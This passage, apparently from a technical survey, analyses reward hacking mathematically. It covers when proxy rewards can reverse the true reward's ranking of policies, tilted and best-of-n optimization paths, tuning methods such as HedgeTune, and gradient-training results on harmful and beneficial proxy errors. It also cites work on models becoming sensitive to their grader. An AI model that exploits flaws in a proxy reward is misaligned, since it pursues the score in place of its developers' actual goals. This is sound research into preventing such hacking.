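The exploring policy has the same return under both rewards, because they differ only for an action it never takes. That return lies between the proxy return of π₀₁, which is 1, and its true return, which is 1.1. So the proxy ranks the exploring policy above π₀₁, while the true reward ranks it below. The two rewards are unhackable on the set of all four deterministic policies, but adding a policy that explores 1% of the time in one state makes them hackable. The reversal occurs for any exploration probability above 0 and below about 0.017. Above that, the exploring policy is better than π₀₁ under both rewards.

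The reversal remains when both policies explore, not just one. If all four policies take the other action with probability 0.01 in every state, the proxy returns of π₀₀ and π₀₁ are about 1.06 and 1.04, while their true returns are about 1.06 and 1.14. The four exploring policies are a finite set, so Theorem 2 guarantees that the true reward has some unhackable proxy on them, but it is a different proxy from the one used here.

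This fragility affects every pair of rewards that is unhackable but not equivalent, because one reward must tie two policies that the other separates. An arbitrarily small change in those policies can break the tie in either direction without changing how the other reward ranks them. If the tie is in the proxy, the resulting loss can be nearly the whole difference in true return between the two policies.

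### How much a proxy can leave out

Theorem 2 proves that a proxy exists but does not show how much simpler it is than the true reward. The proof stops at the first tie, so the resulting proxy may differ only slightly from the true reward. A larger change is sometimes possible. In the table above, the last reward can rise from 1.1 to 7/3 before any preference reverses. But the range of such changes shrinks quickly as the number of policies grows.

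Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can safely omit details if the omitted details together matter less than any detail it includes. In the cleaning robot example, this rule is too permissive if "details" means rooms. For instance, the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen could be [1, 1.5, 0.9] and the proxy rewards [1, 1.5, 0]. The omitted kitchen is worth less than either other room, but cleaning the attic and kitchen has a higher true return than cleaning the bedroom (1.9 against 1.5) and a lower proxy return (1 against 1.5). If a proxy copies some rooms' values and omits the rest, the omission is safe exactly when the omitted rooms' total value is no more than the smallest nonzero difference between the values of two combinations of included rooms.

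Suppose the proxy includes ten rooms and all 1,024 combinations of them have different values. These values lie between zero and the total, so at least two of them differ by no more than 1/1,023 of the total. The proxy is therefore unhackable only if the rooms it omits are together worth less than a thousandth of the rooms it includes. It can omit a larger share of the value when all rooms are worth the same, because many combinations then tie. If every room is worth 1, the proxy can omit at most one room, however large the house is.

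A deterministic policy chooses one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so in general there are |A|^|S| such policies, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes. With only 20 states and 4 actions, that is about 1.1 trillion policies. Some may have the same visit counts, since choices in states a policy never reaches have no effect. If all the policies have different returns, though, at least two of those returns differ by no more than about a trillionth of the range from worst to best.

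Restricting the comparison to a finite set of policies therefore helps little by itself. A computer stores each weight of a neural network with limited precision, so the network can represent only finitely many policies, and Theorem 2 applies to them. But these policies can be so close together that an unhackable proxy has to reproduce the true reward almost exactly. The theorem is useful when the policies are few and far apart.

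Finding the proxy is a separate problem. If the list of policies is short and their visit counts are known, the designer can write each preference that the proxy must not reverse as a linear inequality in the rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives efficient algorithms for a related task, which is to construct a reward that produces a required ordering of behaviours or determine that none exists. Both approaches require the designer to know how the true reward ranks the policies, and a designer who knows that can pick the best policy from the list without a proxy.

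The deterministic case does offer one guarantee that extends beyond the finite set. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the visit counts of every stochastic policy are a weighted average of those of deterministic policies. The stochastic policy's return is the same weighted average of their returns, so it can't beat the best deterministic policy. If a proxy is unhackable on the deterministic policies and only one of them has the highest proxy return, that policy must also have the highest true return. Any deterministic policy with a higher true return would form a reversal with it. In the two-state example, the policy is π₁₀. An optimizer that always reached the proxy's optimum would therefore end at the policy with the highest true return, even if it passed through reversals on the way. The guarantee fails if the proxy has a tie at the top, as [1, 1, 0] does between cleaning all three rooms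 and skipping the kitchen. It also requires that training finds the optimum, which Skalse and colleagues declined to assume.

### Saved checkpoints and greedy decoding

Some machine learning procedures compare only a short list of policies. The most common list is a set of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, to test whether training makes the model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. Four checkpoints form only six pairs. Anyone who can measure both returns can easily check such a list for reversals by sorting the checkpoints by proxy return and seeing whether the true return ever falls from one proxy level to a higher one. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, also gives a finite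 list if one considers only a few values of n.

*PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy to choose from such a list. The researchers train language models to understand implied meanings, and a second language model judges whether each answer is correct. They save a checkpoint after every update, which gives fewer than a hundred per run, and select one by its score on up to 600 new questions. The same judge supplies both this score and the correctness part of the training reward. On 100 answers that two of the researchers reviewed, the judge agreed with the human verdict 80% of the time. If the judge's score and true quality were unhackable on the saved checkpoints, a checkpoint with a higher expected score could not be worse. The 80% agreement does not establish unhackability, because it was measured on single answers, not on the ranking of checkpoints. The score on up to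 600 questions is also only an estimate of the expected score.

Park and colleagues select checkpoints at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable next token, or piece of text. In theory, this method, called greedy decoding, makes a language model a deterministic policy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that limited numerical precision can make the results of greedy decoding vary between runs.

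*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports how much a language model's answers can vary at temperature 0. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The main cause is that a server processes several users' requests together, and how many it processes can change the order in which it adds numbers, which affects rounding. When Thinking Machines kept this order the same, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds.

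A greedy model on an ordinary server is thus a slightly stochastic policy. Its 8 deviations in 1,000 are close to the one per cent exploration rate that broke the two-state proxy, although nobody has shown that such variation reverses a ranking of real models. A list of these models is still finite, but a proxy that ties two exactly deterministic policies may not tie the versions that users receive.

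A more serious difficulty is that a guarantee for the greedy versions of the checkpoints does not cover the stochastic policies that the optimizer is improving. Park and colleagues sample answers at temperature 1 during training, so each update depends on how a stochastic policy performs.

In Theorem 2, the set of policies is fixed before the proxy is chosen, but in training the proxy helps determine which checkpoints appear. Suppose a designer saves the checkpoints from one run, constructs a proxy that is unhackable on them, and trains again with it from the same start. The new proxy gives different updates, so the second run can produce policies that were not among the saved checkpoints.

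## Policies along a single path of increasing optimization

A training run passes through many more policies than anyone saves. If these policies form a continuous curve, there are infinitely many of them, so Theorem 2 does not cover them. If policies can vary in at least two directions, the curve also contains no open set, so Theorem 1 does not cover them either. The two infinite sets from Skalse and colleagues mentioned earlier show why the shape of such a set matters.

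### Two sets built from three policies

Both examples use three policies, A, B and C. The true reward ranks A above B and B above C, while the proxy ranks A first and ties B and C. The cleaning robot with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0] fits if A cleans the attic and the kitchen, B cleans only the kitchen, and C does nothing. The true returns are then 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy returns are 1, 0 and 0.

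The first set contains A and every mixture of B and C, so the robot either cleans both the attic and the kitchen, or cleans only the kitchen with some probability between 0 and 1. Every mixture has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of at most 1, so A scores higher than all of them under both rewards, and the mixtures tie under the proxy. The proxy therefore never reverses the true reward's ordering of two policies. It is also neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, so the two rewards form a non-trivial unhackable pair on an infinite set.

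The second set contains B and every mixture of A and C. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.25 and otherwise does nothing. This policy has a proxy return of 0.25 and a true return of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a lower proxy return, 0, but a higher true return, 1. The same reversal occurs for any probability strictly between 0 and 0.5. The paper prints the same formula for both sets, but its figure shows this kind of reversal, between a policy on the edge from A to C and one on the edge from A to B.

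The proxy ties B and C in both sets. In the first, every policy close to C has the same proxy return as C, so it also ties with B. In the second, a policy very close to C has a higher proxy return than B but a lower true return. Skalse and colleagues say their account of infinite sets is incomplete, and they give no general test.

### Unhackability on a path

A path is a family of policies π_β, where β measures the strength of optimization and the proxy return rises strictly with β. The pair of proxy and true rewards is unhackable on a path if the true return never falls as β increases. A fall of any size produces a reversal, even if the true return later recovers.

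For language models, a common path starts from a trade-off between a high proxy reward and a small departure from the initial policy π₀. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, take this trade-off as their starting point. For a single prompt with possible answers y, the policy should maximize

J_proxy(π) − D(π‖π₀)/β,

where D is the KL divergence. The solution is to tilt the initial policy towards answers with a high proxy reward:

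π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(β R̂(y)) / Z(β).

Here R̂(y) is the proxy reward of answer y, and Z(β) is the sum of π₀(y) exp(β R̂(y)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this is the maximum, substitute the formula into D(π‖π_β). The objective then equals

(ln Z(β) − D(π‖π_β))/β,

and only the divergence depends on π. It is smallest, at zero, when π = π_β.

At β = 0 the policy is π₀, and as β grows it concentrates on the answers with the highest proxy reward. Nobody can sample from these policies exactly with a real language model, because Z(β) is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates one of these policies, and the strength of the penalty determines which one. The intermediate policies in a training run depend on how gradient steps change the network's parameters, and they need not lie on this path.

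### The covariance condition

The formula for π_β gives the slope of the true return directly. The derivative of ln Z(β) is the current proxy return, so each answer's probability changes at the rate

dπ_β(y)/dβ = π_β(y) (R̂(y) − J_proxy(π_β)).

Answers with an above-average proxy reward gain probability, and the others lose it. Multiplying by the true reward R(y) and adding up over all answers gives

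dJ_true/dβ = E_β[R R̂] − E_β[R] E_β[R̂] = Cov_β(R, R̂),

the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. The same calculation with R̂ in place of R gives the variance of the proxy reward, so the proxy return always rises unless all answers score the same. The pair is therefore unhackable on the path exactly when the covariance is never negative at any β on it.

One can also write the covariance as a sum over pairs of answers:

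Cov_β(R, R̂) = Σ π_β(y) π_β(y′) (R(y) − R(y′)) (R̂(y) − R̂(y′)),

where each pair counts once. A pair contributes a positive amount if the two rewards agree on which answer is better, and a negative amount if they disagree. If they disagree on no pair, the path is unhackable from any initial policy. Otherwise the result depends on how much probability the policy gives to the answers they disagree about, and this changes with β.

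Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated under the base policy. On this path, that means their covariance is positive at β = 0, so a small amount of optimization increases the true reward. The covariance may still become negative at larger β.

The cleaning robot shows why the initial policy matters. If it initially cleans each room independently, tilting towards the proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves the kitchen's probability unchanged, just as gradient ascent did, so the true return under [1, 1, 1] never falls. Now suppose the kitchen is worth 3, and the robot initially chooses with equal probability between cleaning the attic and bedroom and cleaning only the kitchen. The first option has a higher proxy reward (2 against 0) but a lower true reward (2 against 3). The covariance between the proxy and true rewards is −0.5, so the true return falls from the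 start.

With several prompts, the slope is the average of the covariances within each prompt. The average true return can therefore keep rising while the answers to some prompts get worse.

### Why a smooth path leaves no room for partial agreement

A proxy and a true reward can count as unhackable on a path even if the true return stays level while the proxy return rises. A short derivation shows that smooth paths nevertheless rule out pairs that are unhackable without being equivalent, although finite sets of policies allow them.

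Suppose both returns are analytic functions of β, meaning that near every point a convergent power series gives their values. This holds for the tilted policies when there are finitely many answers, because each return is then a ratio of sums of exponentials. Suppose also that the true return never decreases as β increases and is not constant.

1. The derivative of the true return is never negative, and it is not zero everywhere.
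2. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere on an interval has only isolated zeros there.
3. Between any two strengths β < β′, the derivative is therefore positive except at finitely many points, so the true return is strictly higher at β′.
4. The proxy return also rises strictly, so both rewards rank the policies on the path by β. They are equivalent on it.

An analytic path therefore has no non-trivial unhackable pairs, just like a set that contains an open set. But equivalence on a path requires much less of the proxy than equivalence on an open set. For example, let three outputs have base probabilities 0.7, 0.29 and 0.01, proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2, and true rewards 0, −0.05 and 1. The two rewards rank the first two outputs in opposite orders. The covariance of the rewards is still positive for every β ≥ 0, because the third output gains probability fast enough to outweigh this.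 The true return rises steadily from −0.0045 towards 1 as β increases, so the rewards are equivalent on the path. They are not equivalent over all policies, because always producing the second output gives a higher proxy return but a lower true return than always producing the first.

The argument requires the path to be smooth. Suppose only the bedroom has true value, the proxy is [1, 1, 0], and an optimizer raises the probability of cleaning the attic from 0 to 1, then does the same for the bedroom. The proxy return rises throughout, while the true return stays at 0 for the first half and then rises. The two rewards are a non-trivial unhackable pair, which is possible because the path has a corner where the optimizer switches from the attic to the bedroom.

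### An example with three outputs

Keep the same base probabilities and proxy rewards, but let the true rewards be 0, 1 and −1. The second output is good, and the third is a rare exploit that the proxy prefers to everything else. Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the current probabilities, the covariance is

p₁p₂ − 2p₁p₃ − 2p₂p₃.

At the start, the exploit is so rare that the first term dominates and the covariance is about 0.18.

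| β | Probabilities of the three outputs | Proxy return | True return | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 1.58 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.55, 0.38 | 1.32 | 0.17 | −0.44 |
| 5 | 0.00, 0.16, 0.83 | 1.83 | −0.67 | −0.28 |

The true return peaks near 0.50 at β ≈ 1.58 and drops below its starting value at β ≈ 2.73. Up to the peak, the rewards are equivalent on the path, even though the output with the highest proxy reward has the lowest true reward. More generally, if the covariance is positive at the start, the pair is unhackable on some initial stretch of the path. Using the covariance to find where that stretch ends requires knowing the true rewards.

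Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the output with the highest proxy reward out of n draws from the initial policy, gives a different path and needs no training. Number the outputs from lowest to highest proxy reward, and let F_i be the total base probability of outputs 1 to i. The best of n draws is output i if all draws are at or below i but not all are below i, which has probability

F_i^n − F_{i−1}^n.

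In the example, F₁ = 0.7 and F₂ = 0.99, so the true return is 2 × 0.99^n − 0.7^n − 1. It rises from 0.28 at n = 1 to a peak near 0.79 at n = 8, then falls below its starting value at n = 45 and below zero at n = 69. Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking by comparing the result only with the base policy, so by their definition it begins at n = 45. The path contains reversals as soon as it reaches n = 9.

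Best-of-n achieves a much higher true return here than tilting at the same KL divergence from the base. The policy at n = 8 has a divergence of about 0.96. The tilted policy at that divergence has a higher proxy return, 1.08 against 1.02, because tilting maximizes proxy return for a given divergence, but its true return is only 0.40. Tilting multiplies the odds of the exploit against the good output by e^β, whereas best-of-n can raise the exploit's probability to at most n times its base value.

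Tilting depends on the size of the proxy rewards as well as their order, while best-of-n depends only on their order. Replacing each proxy reward with its percentile under the base policy, with each output spread evenly over its share of the percentiles, leaves best-of-n unchanged but raises the peak true return under tilting from 0.50 to about 0.76.

A guarantee for one of these paths does not extend to the other, even if both stop at their peaks. Best-of-3 has a proxy return of 0.69 and a true return of 0.60, while the tilted policy at its peak has a higher proxy return, 0.80, and a lower true return, 0.50. True return never falls as proxy return rises along either path up to its peak, but a developer who switches from best-of-3 to the tilted policy because its proxy return is higher gets a worse model.

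Wahi computes a similar example with five outputs and two proxies. The first proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. The true return rises from 0.3085 at the base to about 0.666 under tilting and 0.680 under best-of-n, and then falls on both paths. The second proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and both methods reduce the true return from the start. The covariance at the base is about 0.10 for the first proxy and −0.03 for the second, so its sign distinguishes the two cases before any optimization.

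### How often the true return can change direction

Khalaf and colleagues ask what shapes the curve of true return can take. They replace proxy rewards by percentiles u between 0 and 1, so that answers from the base policy are uniformly distributed, and study methods with one parameter θ. Their Theorem 1 has three conditions:

- For any two settings of θ, the ratio of the stronger setting's probability density to the weaker one's rises strictly with u.
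- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with θ also rises strictly with u.
- The true reward is bounded and non-negative.

The first two conditions mean that increasing θ consistently moves probability towards answers with higher proxy rewards. Best-of-n satisfies both, since its density is n u^(n−1) and the rate in the second condition is 1/n + ln u. Under the theorem's conditions, the true return either moves in one direction as θ increases or reverses direction exactly once.

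This conclusion is too broad. Take four outputs, in order of proxy reward, with base probabilities 0.9, 0.099, 0.0009999 and 0.0000001 and true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1. All three conditions hold for best-of-n. The true return is

1 − 0.9^n + 0.999^n − 0.9999999^n.

It rises to about 0.95 at n = 45, falls to about 0.001 near n = 9,200, and climbs towards 1 once n reaches the tens of millions, so it changes direction twice. The proof relies on a classical theorem by Karlin, which limits how many times the average of a fixed function can change sign as the distribution changes. Khalaf and colleagues apply the theorem to a function that itself changes with θ.

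For best-of-n, a correct limit follows from the probabilities given earlier. Let R_i be the true reward of output i. Going from n to n + 1 changes the true return by

Σ (R_{i+1} − R_i) (1 − F_i) F_i^n,

where the sum runs over neighbouring outputs in proxy order. As n varies, a sum of this kind changes sign at most as often as its coefficients do, by an extension of Descartes' rule of signs for polynomials. The coefficients have the signs of R_{i+1} − R_i. The true return therefore turns at most as many times as the true reward does when one lists the outputs from lowest to highest proxy reward. In the three-output example, the true rewards 0, 1, −1 turn once. In the counterexample, 0, 1, 0, 1 turn twice.

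The theorem's conclusion holds for both tilting and best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. This assumption is plausible for a proxy that is reliable except among its highest scores. It doesn't cover averages over prompts, because the average curve can change direction more than once even if the curve for every prompt does so only once.

With at most one turning point, four shapes are possible. Khalaf and colleagues name them and give a test based on the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest proxy percentiles:

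| Shape | True return as optimization increases | Slope at lowest percentile | Slope at highest percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | positive | negative |
| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | negative | positive |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | zero or negative | zero or negative |

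If the true return is not constant, the proxy is unhackable over the whole path only when it improves monotonically with optimization. In reward grokking, the true return also falls along part of the path, although stronger optimization can eventually make up the loss.

The test at the lowest percentile does not work for best-of-n because it assumes that the weakest setting of the method concentrates on the answers with the lowest proxy rewards. Best-of-n with n = 1 instead samples from the base policy. In the paper's illustration, for example, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which has slope zero at u = 0 and a negative slope at u = 1. According to the table, the true return should therefore decline immediately, but under best-of-n it rises from about 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 and n = 13 before falling.

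### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues turn their analysis into a tuning procedure called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards, which could come from a stronger but more expensive reward model. It converts the proxy rewards to percentiles and solves for the parameter at which the slope of the true return is zero. For best-of-n, the equation is

∫ R(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0,

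with the integral running from 0 to 1. In the three-output example, the solution is about 8.3, which rounds to the correct n = 8. If the curve turns more than once, the solution may be the wrong one. In the four-output counterexample, the minimum near n = 9,200 also satisfies the equation.

HedgeTune also works with two variants of best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson sets the number of samples to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, which allows continuous control. When it and the tilted policy are matched on average proxy percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λR̂), so λ = 0 gives a random answer and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The slope of its true return in λ is again a covariance, computed within each pool of n answers and then averaged over pools. The paper's appendix derives this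 form, but the main text prints a plain covariance without the averaging over pools. Theorem 1 does not cover soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues report is numerically harder to tune.

In their first experiment, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small language model and scored them with a reward model, whose scores served as the true reward. They made the proxy by copying these scores and reversing the order among the highest-scoring summaries. For best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at n ≈ 50.

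In the second experiment, the proxies' errors came from training. A model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 answers per prompt, and the true reward was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller proxy models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM. They flipped 25% of the labels at random in half of the training conditions, and ran each condition with four random seeds. They then used each proxy to score the answers to 800 prompts.

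The shape of the curve varied between proxies. Many curves rose and then fell, and this was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Some fell from the start, so the best choice was not to optimize at all. In a few cases the true return stayed flat or fell at small and moderate n and then rose at large n. Where the true return rose and then fell under best-of-n, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached about the same peak and then stayed nearly level as n increased. A nearly level curve can still contain small reversals, but they lower the true return only slightly.

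The true reward in both experiments is also a reward model. In a later conference presentation, Khalaf and colleagues add tests on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two question sets with known answers, so correctness can serve as the true reward. They report that tuning still reduces hacking in these tests, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Changing the proxy can also avoid the decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With standard reward scores, accuracy rises and then falls as n grows. The paper's alternative, caution, adapts pessimism from reinforcement learning, which treats uncertain options as worse than they look. With caution, accuracy keeps improving over the range of n tested. The changed score selects different answers at each n, so it produces a new path of policies.

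HedgeTune keeps the original proxy and stops at the peak. Finding the peak requires true rewards for a sample of answers. A bound on the angle between the two rewards can also determine when to stop and requires less information.

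## Gradient training from a given starting policy

The policies that a gradient training run passes through depend on the proxy, the initial policy, the training time and the parameterization, which is how a network's parameters determine its probabilities. The proxy therefore helps select the policies it is judged on, as it does with saved checkpoints.

### The product of the two gradients

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient ascent with very small steps. The parameters θ move in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest:

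dθ/dt = ∇J_proxy(θ).

Time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. By the chain rule, the two returns change at the rates

dJ_proxy/dt = ‖∇J_proxy‖²,

dJ_true/dt = ⟨∇J_true, ∇J_proxy⟩.

The proxy return strictly increases unless its gradient is zero, in which case the policy stops changing. The true return rises when the inner product of its gradient and the proxy's gradient is positive, and falls when it is negative. A run therefore has no reversals exactly when this inner product is never negative, meaning the angle between the two gradients never exceeds 90 degrees.

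This condition is much weaker than unhackability on an open set, which requires the gradients to point the same way. In the two-state environment at p = q = 0.5, for example, the product is 1.125, even though there are reversals nearby. The condition covers only policies from the same run, so two runs with different starting points can still produce a reversal between them.

For a language model with one prompt and a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each output y, the gradient has a simple form. Its component for output y is

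∂J/∂θ_y = π(y) (R(y) − J).

The bracket is the output's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Each gradient carries a factor π(y), so the product carries its square:

dJ_true/dt = Σ π(y)² (R(y) − J_true) (R̂(y) − J_proxy).

Exponential reweighting, which produces the tilted path, gives the same sum with π(y) in place of π(y)². The difference matters for rare outputs. Take the earlier example of a worthless output, a good one and a rare exploit, with initial probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01:

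| Output | Product of the two advantages | Contribution under reweighting | Contribution under the softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| worthless | 0.087 | 0.061 | 0.0425 |
| good | 0.497 | 0.144 | 0.0418 |
| exploit | −2.163 | −0.022 | −0.0002 |
| total | | 0.183 | 0.0841 |

The exploit contributes about 12% of the derivative under reweighting and about 0.3% under the softmax gradient. The derivative's sign can also differ between the two. At the policy where the true return peaks on the tilted path, the softmax product is still about 0.05, so softmax training would still improve the true return from there.

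The initial policy matters just as much. If the good output and the exploit both start with probability 0.15, the softmax product is −0.0225, and the true return falls from the start of training.

Real networks share parameters across outputs. A simple model of this is the linear softmax policy, in which each output has a feature vector φ(y) and a logit ⟨φ(y), θ⟩. Training on one output then also moves the logits of outputs with similar features. Suppose all three feature vectors have length 1, and the good output's vector has an inner product of 0.9 with the exploit's, while the worthless output's is orthogonal to both. The exploit's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.197, compared with 0.017 when all the vectors are orthogonal. Nearly all of the 0.197 comes from the training signal for the good output.

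### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which wrong proxy rewards matter in this setting. They study linear softmax policies with a single input, rewards between −1 and 1, and gradient flow with exact gradients, so their theory leaves out the noise that comes from sampling. They sort errors by their effect on how quickly the true return rises:

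| Error in the proxy | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| wrong reward, but below the initial average proxy reward | usually benign | the output's advantage is always negative, so it attracts no probability |
| wrong reward for an output that is initially very rare | benign | its small probability scales down its effect on the gradient |
| low reward for a mediocre output | can be beneficial | training does not stall on that output |
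| high reward for a bad output | harmful | maximizing the proxy can lead to the bad output |
| middling reward for a bad output that is more likely than the best one | harmful | training can stall on the bad output |

The first row has two exceptions. The error is harmful if the underrated output is the best one, and training can make a low-scoring output more likely if its features are similar to those of high-scoring outputs.

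The beneficial case is the paper's main theoretical result. Suppose the best output is rare and a mediocre one is common. Even when training uses the true reward, the mediocre output's logit grows faster at first, because its higher probability outweighs its smaller advantage. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output, where the gradient nearly vanishes, so it takes a long time to leave. With orthonormal features (orthogonal vectors of length 1), Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward takes time at least of order q^(−14/13) to reach a near-best true return, where q is the best output's initial probability. Training on a proxy that gives the mediocre output the lowest reward reaches that return in time at most of order 1/q.

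The difference between these times grows without limit as q shrinks, but the ratio between the two bounds grows slowly. Making q a million times smaller only about triples the ratio. The proof also assumes that the starting policy gives the mediocre output at least 80% of the probability. In the paper's small experiments, that output starts at 50% and training stalls in the same way.

A beneficial error in this sense can still begin with a reversal. In one of those experiments the true rewards are 1 for the best output, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for three others. The initial probabilities are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.15 for each of the three. The proxy lowers the mediocre output's reward to −1. The product of the gradients at the start is then

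0.05² × 1 × 1.9 − 0.5² × 0.8 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.15² × 1 × 0.1 = −0.0085.

The true return falls at first because training removes probability from an output that is better than average. It later recovers and reaches its maximum sooner than it would have if training had used the true reward. Someone who cares about the end of the run would accept this proxy, but it would not satisfy a guarantee against reversals.

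Feature similarity can reverse the classification. If the best and the mediocre output have sufficiently similar features, and the lengths of those features meet certain conditions, rewarding the mediocre output helps raise the probability of the best one. Giving the mediocre output a low reward can then keep the policy from ever approaching the best output.

Shang and colleagues tested the stalling effect on language models by asking for answers that satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb and using words in alphabetical order of their first letters. One proxy gave a reward of 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave a reward of 1 only if both were satisfied. When one constraint was initially much easier for Qwen3-1.7B, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing proxy, the model learned both constraints in roughly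 half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both proxies tended to work well.

### A bound for errors on rare outputs

Proposition 2 of Shang and colleagues makes the claim about rare outputs exact. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set Z of outputs, by at most Δ. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector, and compare two runs from the same initial policy π₀, one trained on each reward. If

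π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)),

then at every time up to T the two policies differ by at most ε in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. The proof has four steps:

1. No logit can change faster than 2B², so no output's probability can grow at a relative rate above 4B². The probability of Z stays below π₀(Z) exp(4B²T).
2. At the same parameters, the gradients of the two returns differ by at most 2BΔ times the current probability of Z.
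3. A small gap between the two runs' parameters can itself cause further divergence, but by at most a factor of exp(6B²T), because the gradient changes at a limited rate as the parameters move.
4. Combining these bounds keeps the parameters within ε/B of each other, and the total variation distance is at most B times that gap.

The exponents 4 and 6 add up to the 10 in the condition, which makes it very demanding. With feature vectors of length at most 1, errors of at most 1, T = 1 and ε = 0.01, the wrongly scored outputs must have a total initial probability of at most about 9 in 10 million. At T = 2 the limit is about 4 in 100 billion. The paper's small experiments use a learning rate of 0.1, at which T = 1 corresponds to only ten steps.

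Shang and colleagues do not discuss reversals, but the proposition implies a limit on their size. Here, the proxy run is the one trained on the proxy reward, and the true run is the one trained on the true reward.

1. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so two policies within ε of each other have true returns within 2ε of each other.
2. In the true run, the true return never falls.
3. Take two times s < t, both at most T. The proxy run's true return at t is at least the true run's at t minus 2ε. That is at least the true run's at s minus 2ε, which is at least the proxy run's at s minus 4ε.

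So the true return can drop by at most 4ε during the run, or 0.04 in the numerical example. It cannot fall more than 2ε below its initial value, because both runs start from the same policy.

The assumption that the two rewards agree exactly outside Z is hard to meet. It fits a program that checks answers correctly except for a few loopholes. But a reward model learned from human preferences is likely to be slightly wrong about almost every answer, so Z would include nearly everything. Any particular long answer from a language model may have a tiny probability, but the limit applies to the combined probability of all wrongly scored answers.

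### One reward model, four language models

Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, running every combination three times. Each run made two passes over about 9,800 prompts, with a weak KL penalty. A further reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. One of the 13, internlm2-1_8b-reward, gave very different results depending on where training started:

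| Initial language model | Change in true reward with internlm2-1_8b-reward | Change with the other twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | +0.238 to +0.374 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | +0.212 to +0.275 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | +0.348 to +0.457 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | +2.011 to +2.257 |

This reward model was the best of the 13 for OLMo and the worst for the other three. A separate test supports the result. A GPT model compared answers from before and after training, and it preferred those from the trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in only 0.9% of comparisons, against about 70% to 76% with the other reward models.

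A standard accuracy score does not reveal this, because it does not depend on which language model is being trained. On pairs of answers that ArmoRM had ranked, internlm2-1_8b-reward chose the higher-ranked answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 77.8% for RM-Gemma-2B, which improved all four language models.

The paper proposes a score that takes the initial policy into account. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers have proxy rewards below the language model's average for that prompt. The new score usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it ranked internlm2-1_8b-reward above four reward models that improved the language model.

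These experiments compare the start of training with the end. The two large losses in true reward imply reversals if the proxy return rose over the same runs, as it is meant to during training. The gains do not rule out reversals within a run, since the true reward could have peaked earlier and then declined.

### Reward variance and the choice of proxy

An earlier paper from the same group explains part of the dependence on the initial policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy reward over the outputs that a policy produces for a prompt. With a separate logit per output, the squared length of the proxy gradient is

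Σ π(y)² (R̂(y) − J_proxy)²,

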